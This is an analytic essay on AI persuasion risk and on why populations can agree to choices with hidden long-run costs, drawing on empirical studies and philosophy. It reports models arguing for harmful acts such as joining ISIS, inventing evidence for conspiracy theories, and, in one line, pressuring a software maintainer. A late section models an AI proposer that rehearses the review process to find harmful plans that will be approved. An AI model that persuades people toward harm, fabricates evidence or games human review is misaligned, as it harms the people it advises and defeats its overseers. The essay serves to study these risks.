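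The stakes in these experiments were also low. Nobody had to choose a medical treatment, a career or a pension, and it isn't clear how people would respond to the AI if they did. They might check its claims more carefully because a mistake would do them more harm, or they might rely on it more because people most want advice on difficult decisions.

This gap will probably remain for ethical reasons. Costello and colleagues used mock posts because they thought it would be wrong to have people publish conspiracy theories for an experiment. No responsible researcher would talk thousands of people into a choice that was likely to ruin them. Experiments with harmless decisions can help, but evidence on damaging ones will have to come mostly from observing what people do in ordinary life, where causes are much harder to identify.

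### Ability and willingness

In nearly all of this research, AI tries to persuade people because a researcher has told it to. An AI's skill at persuasion doesn't determine whether it would refuse to use that skill for harm, and even a clumsy AI might try to persuade anybody of anything.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, measured models' willingness to persuade separately from their success at it. In their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, one model is told to persuade, another plays the user, and a third judges whether the first model's messages contain an attempt at persuasion. The 600 topics range from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should kidnap people for ransom. Because no real person hears the arguments, the researchers could test requests that would be unethical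 to try on participants, but the test can't show whether the arguments would have worked.

Every model argued for the harmless opinions, and many also argued for harmful acts. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join the terrorist group ISIS. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of the worst cases. GPT-4o refused to argue for 10% to 40% of the clearly harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers trained it on harmful examples. After the researchers told Google about their results, the company changed Gemini, and a later version was more than 50 points less willing to argue for the most extreme topics.

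Costello and colleagues asked four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, while GPT-5.2 complied in 21%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and its participants' belief fell by 14 points even though the model's instructions were to raise belief. The four models came from the same period and were all highly capable, so the gap probably reflects how their developers trained them. This also means a developer can make a model much less willing to mislead people without making it less capable.

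A model's willingness to persuade can also matter outside conversations that researchers set up to study persuasion. In a July 2026 test, a model pressured a real software maintainer.

But such refusals offer little protection against the household service. A model that won't promote conspiracy theories or kidnapping has no reason to refuse a government that wants help explaining how families can save time and money, because the request is lawful and the benefits are real. A model that did refuse would seem broken to its users unless it could explain what would go wrong in the twelfth year.

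## Whether effects on individuals add up across a population

An AI that moves one person's opinion by 13 points hasn't moved a country's opinion by 13 points. It also has to reach people, and some of the change has to last. A simple model multiplies the three:

population shift = share of people reached × average effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

In the follow-up survey for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's effect was 12.9 points straight after a persuasive conversation and 1.9 points months later. If an AI had one such conversation with 30% of a country's adults, the country's average opinion would move by about 3.9 points (0.30 × 12.9) at once and by about 0.6 points months later.

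These are points on an agreement scale, and how many votes they change depends on how many people are close to changing sides. Suppose the country is evenly split and people's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, which puts about two-thirds of them within 30 points of the average. Support would then rise immediately from 50% to about 55% and later fall back to 50.8%. The remaining gain of 0.8 percentage points would decide only a very close referendum.

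This is only an illustration. The 30% and the bell curve are invented, and the model assumes that ordinary citizens respond like paid survey volunteers and act on the opinions they report.

### Getting people to talk

Of the three factors, reach varies the most, as Ben Tappin, who worked on those experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones, so an ordinary message that everyone sees usually has a larger total effect than a brilliant one that few people see.

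Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how many people outside a survey panel would talk to a persuasive chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. The first cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations. The second, which offered $1 to anyone who took part, reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. They estimate that showing the second advertisement to 130 million American adults would lead to 1.1 million such conversations and win about 57,000 votes. This estimate may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

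With 0.9% in place of 30%, the model gives a shift of about 0.1 points at once and less than 0.02 points months later.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots can persuade voters more cheaply than traditional campaigns, but the estimate depends on assumptions that favor the chatbot. They asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest figure for the video, which gave a cost of $100 per persuaded voter, but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. They acknowledge both choices. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than the $48 to $74 they estimate for the chatbot.

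Their chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven more recent models outperformed such advertisements on two issues. But making a model more persuasive doesn't make people more likely to start a conversation with it.

People who already use an assistant don't need an advertisement to start a conversation. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about one person in seven worldwide.

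### Repetition, rivals and word of mouth

The model covers a single conversation, but people who use an assistant every week could hear the same case many times. In the earlier example of monthly chats, the effect on a regular user levelled off at about 9 to 22 points. If 30% of the country took part, the national shift would stay at about 2.6 to 6.5 points for as long as the chats continued.

Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to read with repetition and became more likely to support action. The others found them harder to follow and more exhausting, and became less likely to support it. A campaign with this result would divide a population but might not change its average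 level of support.

If two equally persuasive AIs argue opposite sides to the same people, their effects may largely cancel, and the effect per person in the model becomes the difference between the two effects. This requires someone who wants to argue the other side, which is likely in an election but much less likely when a government offers everybody $1,200 a year.

People whose opinions are changed by an AI can also influence their friends. Suppose that each point of change in one person's opinion shifts their friends' opinions by a fifth of a point in total, and that the friends pass on a fifth of that. The total effect is then 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times the original. It would be many times the original only if people passed on nearly all of the change in their own opinions. People also pass on doubts, so a user who catches the AI in a lie may put off several others.

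### How many people have to agree

Whether a shift of a few points in public opinion is dangerous depends on how many people must agree before the harm can happen. Some harms need only a few officials. For example, if a minister can close the tax offices by signing an order, average public opinion hardly matters.

Other harms occur only when a view has majority support. In the evenly split country, a lasting rise in support to 50.8% would be enough to win a referendum, and the resulting law would also bind the other 49.2%. So a small average effect can have a very large result, but only when the vote is already close.

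A standard can become dominant without everyone choosing it, though it may need more than a majority at first. Suppose the government in the invented country closes an office once fewer than 20% of local households use it. Once more than 80% have switched to the AI service, the rest have to follow, whatever they think of it. If parliament enrols every household automatically, even fewer people have to actively support the service, because opting out takes effort.

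The hardest harm to cause through persuasion is one that needs nearly everyone to agree, such as extinction through people choosing not to have children. If attitudes follow a bell curve, raising support from 50% to 51% takes a shift of 0.025 standard deviations. Raising it from 50% to 99% takes 2.33, over ninety times as much, because the last people to agree are those with the strongest reasons to refuse. Even if an AI reached every adult and its 12.9-point effect never faded, support in the evenly split country would reach only about 67%. Similarly, about half of those who began the experiments as opponents still didn't support the position immediately after talking to the AI.

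The bell curve probably makes near-unanimity look too easy, because people who refuse something often belong to communities that encourage them to keep refusing.

Countries can also refuse. If each of 195 governments had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them accepted would be 0.95^195, or about 1 in 22,000. But governments that consult the same AI don't decide independently. If its advice largely determined their decisions, the chance that all of them accepted could be much closer to 95%.

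### One bias, many users

When people have many different advisers, some of the errors cancel out. If 1,000 equally popular advisers each typically push their clients 2 points in one direction or the other at random, the country's average opinion moves by only about 2/√1,000, or 0.06 points. If everybody uses a single adviser with a bias of that size, the average moves by 2 points, about thirty times as far.

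Real sources of information have never been as independent as the 1,000 advisers. Newspapers copy each other, and whole countries have learned history from one textbook. AI isn't a single adviser either, since several companies compete and a chatbot that flatters its users pushes them in different directions. But a few models advise a very large number of people, and if one of them were biased, hundreds of millions would get advice with the same bias.

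In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a hidden political bias affects people who are only looking for help. They assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. Participants used it to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They then played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the AI.

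Many participants moved towards the AI's position even when it conflicted with their party's. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Noticing the bias didn't protect people, although those who said they knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected.

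About 81% of first questions in the opinion task asked what the subject was, as someone might ask a search engine, rather than starting a debate. The neutral version of the model unexpectedly moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction on two of the subjects, which suggests that a model can influence people even when nobody has told it to.

The study was small, the model is now old, and participants had to send the model at least three messages. People are also easiest to influence on subjects they know little about. The results don't show that a biased assistant could change someone's mind about abortion or their choice of party. They are more relevant to the household service, because few people have a firm opinion about how a government should store its clerks' expertise.

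Writing assistants can influence people who never ask a political question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some got suggestions from an AI set up to favour one side. The suggestions changed what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

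*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* extends this result in two experiments with 2,582 participants. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the biased suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did, and that warnings before or after the writing task didn't prevent the shift.

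One explanation is that people partly persuade themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how suggestions draw a writer's attention to certain ideas while the writer is deciding what to say. The writer then adapts the text to their own tone and experience, so the AI's framing of the issue becomes part of the writer's own reasoning. The study can't establish that this causes the change in attitudes, but if it does, that would explain why warnings do so little, since people find it hard to distrust a sentence they remember writing.

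Science News raises the possibility that a biased model with enough users could sway a whole population. The experiments make this plausible but did not test it. They measured attitudes soon after people had used a biased tool, and they did not include disagreement from friends who used differently biased tools.

### When AI learns from the people it advises

An AI's bias might also grow over time, because developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and earlier models have influenced both. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives some evidence for one half of this loop, AI's influence on people. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed.

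In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that the whole loop could entrench false beliefs across a population. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. Lock-in to the household service is different, because a country can be stuck with the service even if everyone has come to hate it.

In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity, which could be the long-run cost of the household service. In each round, everyone receives new but imperfect evidence. An AI combines their estimates and reports the result, and they adjust their estimates in response. They mistakenly treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions. As a result, they count those opinions twice and become too confident, and the AI includes that overconfidence in its next report.

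Whether the error dies out depends on trust. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's report, where a weight of 1 means taking it at face value. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. Otherwise its estimates converge on the truth. With 100 people and one AI, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 for the group to go wrong.

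This threshold is hard to apply to real populations because the prediction depends on how the weights shrink as the number of users grows. With 1.2 billion users, weights of about 0.00003 would be enough, which would make false consensus almost unavoidable. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI gave all its users together only the weight of one witness, (N − 1) × λ₁ would equal 1, and the group would reach a false consensus only if people gave the AI's report more than its face value. Fact-checking and evidence that the AI gets from other sources would also pull people back towards the truth.

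The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents as members of the public and another AI as an expert whose opinions came from the group. They used four questions from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, the agents converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in language as well as in equations, but the agents had instructions about how far to trust the expert and received no new evidence from the world. Outside the simulation, people who believed the household service was harmless would eventually have to explain a wrongly refused claim.

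Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in people's messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after all three model updates they could study, though other measures gave mixed results for one update. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

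They call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. Users' messages might become less varied because people had learned which tasks the new version did well. A fall in diversity also doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false. Companies that run chatbots could test the hypothesis much better by randomly giving some users a version that hadn't learned from recent conversations and comparing the two groups' beliefs a year later.

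### Labels and gatekeepers

Telling people that a written argument comes from an AI has mostly done little to weaken its influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports this result for policy messages. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others, and found no detectable difference in how much it persuaded them, either immediately or five weeks later.

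*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health communication, describes exceptions in which the label "AI-written" made messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. Labels also work better on pictures. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in what they implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. A label on an AI assistant adds nothing, since its users already know they are talking to an AI.

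Controlling access to platforms could limit AI persuasion more than labels would. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messaging services and social networks already check who their users are, and they expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves. A campaign with a very persuasive chatbot might then be unable to reach most of the people it wanted to persuade. Cheap access to persuasive AI could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, so that no single group dominated.

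But even if every campaign had access to the same AI, the company that built it could still decide which positions it would argue for.

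## Why people can agree on a choice and miss its long-run cost

Whoever decides what an AI argues for still has to win people's agreement, and agreement is usually good evidence that people benefit. If ten million households sign up for a service and stay with it, most of them have probably gained. Economists also have a stricter standard, the Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Two neighbours who swap a spare ladder for a spare wheelbarrow have made a Pareto improvement, provided that nobody else was borrowing the ladder.

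A win-win choice can fail to be a Pareto improvement, because it only has to look good to the people consulted when they make it, while a Pareto improvement has to turn out well for everybody. This can happen in four ways. The cost may fall on people who had no say, or build up over steps that each seem worth taking. It may come from something nobody foresaw. Or people may have changed so much by the time it arrives that they no longer see it as a cost.

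### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose a thousand people can each adopt a new device. Anyone who adopts it gains 10 units of welfare but lowers the welfare of each of the 999 others by 0.02. Each person is better off adopting it whatever the others do, because refusing wouldn't protect them from other people's devices. So everyone adopts it, and each person gains 10 units but loses 999 × 0.02 = 19.98, for a net loss of 9.98.

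Everyone in this example judges their own interests correctly, and each device does too little harm to complain about. The early users have good reason to recommend it. When 500 people have adopted the device, each of them is at 10 − 499 × 0.02 = +0.02, still slightly better off than at the start, while everyone else is at about −10. Someone who adopts it at that point moves from −10 to 0. A survey would find contented users and unhappy holdouts, and a well-meaning government might respond by helping the holdouts to adopt.

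These thousand people all say yes if a pollster asks whether they want the device, but they all say no if the pollster first explains the figures and then asks whether they want everyone to have it. A single vote on the whole arrangement would therefore protect them, though it wouldn't protect anyone without a vote.

Small harms to others don't always add up to a loss. If each device harmed the others by 0.005 instead of 0.02, everyone would end up at about +5, as happens with many useful inventions. But people often see that each harm is small and don't add them up. The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) describes an argument by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. The drive gives him some pleasure and normally does no meaningful harm through the atmosphere, so he concludes that global warming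 isn't his fault. Whether or not he is right about fault, a billion drivers can reason the same way, and their combined emissions do meaningful harm.

In the invented country, a household that enrols in the service saves $1,200 a year and makes the old offices slightly less worth keeping. With ten million households, universal enrolment leaves everyone poorer if each enrolment costs every other household more than about a hundredth of a cent a year. No family could detect a loss that small or prevent it by staying out. Children have even less control because they can't enrol or vote, yet they will live with the service longest.

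The story about people giving up on having children has the same structure. A contributor to *Debate*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of depopulation, points out that couples decide whether to have a child and bear most of the costs but get few of the benefits. These couples fail to provide a benefit to others, while the device's users impose a cost on others, but in both cases much of the choice's effect falls on people who didn't make it. The contributor also worries that the decline feeds on itself, since policy and culture seem to have become less supportive of parents as births have fallen. That would make the decline harder to reverse, though the post doesn't measure this effect.

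### Steps that each look worth taking

A person who knows everything relevant, and whose choices affect nobody else, can still end up in a terrible situation by agreeing to one step after another. The standard example comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with 1,001 settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try all the settings before returning to his current one and deciding whether to stay there or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never move back down.

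Each week, he seems to feel no worse for taking the extra money. If he always takes it, he ends up with $10 million and in such constant pain that he would give all the money back to be rid of the device. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that the pain needn't be extreme at any one moment, since it will last for the rest of his life.

The self-torturer's preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard theories of rational choice require preferences to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. He breaks this rule, but it is hard to say which preference he should give up, because they all look like ordinary wishes for more money and less pain.

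Quinn's solution is for the man to pick an acceptable stopping point in advance, say setting 300, and stick to it. According to *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the prevailing theory of rational choice doesn't allow this, because at 300 he would still prefer to stop at 301. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends sticking to the plan by appealing to regret. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains his view, if the man changes his plan merely because he now prefers one more step, he will have the same reason to change it next week, and he can foresee that he will regret the result.

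White thinks this can't be the whole explanation. A man who never makes a plan and assumes he will stop in time can drift all the way to 1,000 without abandoning any intention, yet he has still gone wrong. White proposes judging each step by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not anyone adopted it.

This proposal works well for governments, which often close things without deciding how many to keep. Suppose the invented country has 200 benefit offices and closes two a month. Each closure saves money, and none noticeably affects the country's ability to take the work back. A reasonable plan at the start might have kept 20 offices open. No minister made such a plan, but on White's view the closure that cut the number from 20 to 19 was still a mistake.

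The weakness of any such plan is that 19 offices would have done about as well as 20, so a treasury official can fairly ask why the government can't close one more. The University of Reading notes the same difficulty with climate choices, where the reasons for choosing an approximate number are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher one. An arbitrary limit may still be much better than none, because the official's question will sound just as fair when 19 offices are left.

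Some philosophers deny that the individual steps are harmless. If a thousand steps together do more harm than $10 million can make up for, they argue, the average step must do more harm than $10,000 can make up for. *Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) suggests how the man could discover this. During a trial period, he describes each setting many times, in random order and in his own words. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. That would be evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even though he can't feel the difference in a single comparison.

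Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the man may care only about how he feels now, which would make statistics about his descriptions irrelevant. They also think no single step has to be irrational. Writing a good book takes many hours of typing, but no particular hour is necessary, so someone can fail to write the book even though no single wasted hour was the mistake. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that the self-torturer's case is only the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and that it gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

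The disagreement matters in practice for a country. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, an inquiry in the thirteenth year could examine every closure order and find none unreasonable. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, the country could have measured the harm as it went along, for instance by testing once a year how quickly the remaining offices could take over ten thousand households. Such tests would show no difference from one closure to the next, but they might show a large one between the first year and the sixth. I find it hard to see why a government would care only about how things feel at the moment, so the statistical answer looks stronger here than it does for the man with the dial.

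A vote wouldn't necessarily help. Chrisoula Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) extends Quinn's puzzle to a group whose members have no conflicts of interest. They can still damage their environment badly by following well-informed, easily understood preferences. A parliament that votes on one office at a time is in the same position, even if every member wants the same thing.

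### Costs that nobody foresees

The self-torturer can try setting 1,000 before he decides anything, whereas a country can't try out the twelfth year of the household service.

Economists who study contracts use the term "unforeseen contingency" for an event that the parties failed to describe. A complete contract would state what each side owes the other in every possible future, but real contracts leave most futures out, partly because the list would be endless and partly because nobody has thought of some of them. People can't put a price on an event they haven't thought of, or refuse an offer because of it.

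*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, argues that parties to a contract can sometimes do without a description of an event if they can foresee how much they might gain or lose. The parliament in the invented country couldn't have listed all the ways in which the service might fail, but it could have required the contractor to pay for reopening the offices if more than 2% of refusals turned out to be wrong, for whatever reason. However, by the twelfth year no public employee can tell whether a refusal was wrong, so the clause would have worked only if the parliament had foreseen that problem.

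Some philosophers think our ignorance is far greater. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we know almost nothing about most of the consequences of our actions, and that this is a serious problem for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the worry with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. That child's whole life and descendants are then among the effects of helping the old lady.

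We can't assume that such effects cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each adding or subtracting one unit of good at random, the total will typically be about 100 units from zero, because the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. That could easily outweigh the good of helping someone across a road.

Greaves replies that these effects give us no reason to act differently. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past her. We have no evidence that either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out when we compare the expected results. Another reply to Lenman, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, likewise holds that effects we can't know about count neither for nor against any option.

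The reply depends on treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them, and that principle can lead to contradictions. If we know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be one half when we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", and much less when we list every colour. Lenman rejects the principle. Greaves thinks some restricted version must be right, since without one, doctors and scientists could hardly learn from medical trials. I think she is right about the old lady, and the mere possibility that enrolling in the household service leads to a dictator's birth is no argument against enrolling.

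She takes a second kind of ignorance more seriously, where we have some reason to think the long-run effects favour each option and no clear way to weigh the reasons. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

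Greaves also mentions a concern, raised by Emily Clough, that closely resembles the household service example. If outside donors pay for front-line health care in a poor country, its government may provide less care, and its citizens may stop demanding care from the government. The same good service causes both the benefit and the damage, and comparing them requires guessing how a government will behave for decades.

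A range of probabilities can describe this ignorance. Suppose the service saves the invented country $12 billion a year for twelve years, or $144 billion in total, and a collapse with no clerks left would cost $1 trillion. Accepting the service is then better than refusing it, on average, if the chance of a collapse is below 14.4%. If reasonable estimates of that chance run from 2% to 40%, accepting could be worth anywhere from $124 billion more than refusing to $256 billion less.

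Greaves considers several rules for such cases. Under a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so the parliament may neither accept nor refuse. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so the parliament may do either. But we would then learn very little about the long-run cost from a unanimous vote to accept, because a unanimous vote to refuse would have been just as reasonable.

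We probably know something about long-run consequences. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even when we can't trace the effects of a single act. If handing essential work to one supplier has usually gone badly, that counts against doing it again, so it matters how earlier accepted improvements turned out.

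### Judging the result by new standards

People may also approve of a result because it has changed what they care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way and changes their deepest preferences. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say they love it and would never go back, but it isn't clear how much their enthusiasm should mean to someone who is still human. Her real-life example is having a first child.

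Suppose a family in the invented country assigns a value of 30 to being able to deal with the tax office itself and 20 to the convenience of the service. If enrolling means giving up that ability, the family expects a net loss of 10. Suppose it enrols anyway, and after ten years it values the ability at only 5. To the family, the same arrangement now looks like a gain of 15. It is sincerely glad it enrolled, and an opinion poll would count it as satisfied.

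Persuasion could also change people's preferences before they choose. If an AI assistant that a family trusts spends a year gently suggesting that doing their own paperwork is a waste of life, their preferences may have changed by the time they choose, so that the choice counts as a win-win.

The old standards are not always correct. Children who would rather play than learn to read are usually glad later that someone taught them, and almost nobody thinks their gladness is an illusion. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, since they can't work out in advance whether they will enjoy it. That seems sensible for a couple thinking about having children, but it is less helpful to a parliament, which would be changing other people's lives to satisfy its own curiosity.

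When everyone in a country goes through the same change at once, they also have no unchanged compatriots to compare themselves with. New parents have childless friends who can tell them how they've changed, but these people could learn what they used to want only from foreigners and old diaries. In an extreme case, there may be no answer to whether they chose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who changes so completely that none of their concerns last may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices over time.

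Changed standards explain only part of what goes wrong in the invented country. A family that has lost a benefit it was due is worse off by both its old standards and its new ones. Changed standards matter more during the good years, when people stop minding that nobody can check the service's decisions. They would matter most if people accepted something like the offer to copy their minds into a simulated world, because only the copies would be left to judge the result.

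### When the proposer searches for approval

So far nobody has tried to exploit these gaps. Most countries examine large proposals before accepting them, and how well this works depends heavily on where the proposals come from.

Suppose reviewers consider 1,000 ordinary proposals, of which 100 would do serious harm later. They catch 95 of the harmful ones and approve the other 5, along with all 900 harmless ones. Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 proposals come instead from someone who looks for harmful plans that will pass review and submits only those. Of the remaining 950 ordinary proposals, 95 are harmful, and reviewers approve 4.75 of those on average.

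| Proposals that pass review | All 1,000 ordinary | 50 from a searching proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 855 |
| Harmful, ordinary | 5 | 4.75 |
| Harmful, found by searching | 0 | 50 |
| Harmful share of all approved | 5 / 905 = 0.6% | 54.75 / 909.75 = 6.0% |

The harmful share has risen about elevenfold, although the reviewers are just as careful as before and 95% of the proposals come from the same sources. Their 95% success rate applied to the proposals they were used to seeing. In the second case, they catch only 62% of all harmful proposals.

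Making the same kind of review more accurate hardly helps. If the reviewers caught 99% of ordinary harmful plans, the proposer would have to draft about 100 plans to find one that passes, up from about 20. That might be impractical for a human lobbyist, but an AI could do it easily. The harmful share of approved proposals would fall only from 6.0% to 5.6%.

The proposer needs to know in advance what the reviewers will say. If it submitted its 50 plans without knowing this, the reviewers would catch about 47 of them, and the harmful share would be only 0.8%. The danger therefore comes mostly from rehearsing the review before submitting, which requires a copy of the review process or a good enough model of the people who run it. An AI that has helped officials write their reports for years might well have such a model. A review that changes its questions without notice would be harder to rehearse.

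A search for the most popular option can cause harm even when nobody intends it. A company might test hundreds of versions of a service and keep whichever one most people accept. One version charges $100 a year to keep a staff of trained clerks. Another charges nothing and lets the clerks go, which eventually costs the average household more than $100 a year. The second version will win the test. The managers have looked only for what customers like, but their method favours versions whose costs customers can't see.

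This is why the four gaps matter more when somebody is searching for a plan that people will approve. The people who had to approve a plan would reject it if its costs fell on them immediately and visibly. The harmful plans that survive will therefore tend to be those whose costs fall on outsiders, arrive in small steps or appear late, or those that change people enough that they don't mind. The household service does a little of all four. Its contractor could have ended up with that design just by discarding every one that made a focus group uneasy.

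If the 50 proposals came instead from an honest AI that searched for beneficial, acceptable plans, the harmful share would be about 0.5%, slightly lower than with ordinary proposals alone. The reviewers would approve all 50 in either case, so they could learn almost nothing about these plans from their own approval. They would need to know what the AI had been looking for.

### Refusing has unknown effects too

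Rejecting an offer to avoid its unknown long-run costs has unknown long-run costs too. If the parliament turns down the household service, the country might fall behind its neighbours or keep an old system whose mistakes nobody has noticed, and the clerks might all retire anyway.

This reply succeeds against an appeal to ignorance alone. When nothing distinguishes the unknown effects of accepting from those of refusing, they cancel, as they do for the old lady. When there are serious considerations on both sides, the unknown effects don't cancel, but they don't favour refusal either. "We can't know where this will lead" is an equally good argument against every option, including keeping the present arrangements.

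The hidden effects of accepting a plan and of refusing it cancel out only if we have no reason to think they lean one way. We do have a reason if the proposer searched for a plan that would get past reviewers, unless we can trust the proposer's aims. The option of refusing usually hasn't been selected in this way, though it may have been if the clerks' union has spent a year testing arguments against the service.

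People can also overlook the cost of making an irreversible choice, even when everyone is honest. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wilderness now when more will be known later about its worth. A developer who waits can still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. They showed that this is a reason to wait, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The value of being able to choose again after learning more is called option value.

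The invented parliament's third option is to accept the service but keep 500 clerks in training, which costs $40 million a year, or about half a billion dollars over twelve years. If these clerks would let the country recover from a collapse for $50 billion instead of $1 trillion, the expected results, in billions of dollars compared with refusing, are as follows.

| Choice | If the chance of collapse is 2% | If it is 40% |
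|---|---|---|
| Refuse the service | 0 | 0 |
| Accept it and let all the clerks go | +124.0 | −256.0 |
| Accept it and keep 500 clerks | +142.5 | +123.5 |

Keeping the clerks is the best choice across the whole range, so the parliament doesn't have to settle how likely a collapse is, which it couldn't do. Keeping them is better than letting them all go if the chance of a collapse is more than about 1 in 2,000.

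These figures overstate the value of keeping the clerks if 500 people can't rescue ten million households. If the clerks could reduce the trillion-dollar loss by only $10 billion, the chance of a collapse would have to be above about 5% to justify keeping them. The parliament would then be arguing about probabilities again, though over a far smaller sum than before.

Refusing can be irreversible too. A patient who dies during a year's delay can't accept the treatment later, which is the strongest point in Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence despite the risk. Some offers also expire. Option value therefore favours whichever choice keeps more options open, and in the invented country that means accepting the service while keeping a reserve of clerks.

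More options can also harm someone who can't resist the wrong one. *Dynamic choice*, a set of University of Helsinki lecture slides, compares a restaurant that serves pizza, pasta and salad with one that serves only salad. A diner who doesn't know what she will want should prefer the longer menu, but one who knows the pizza will tempt her may prefer the shorter one. The parliament will be tempted to cut the clerks, because they will look like a waste of $40 million in every year that the service works. It might do well to make their funding hard to cut.

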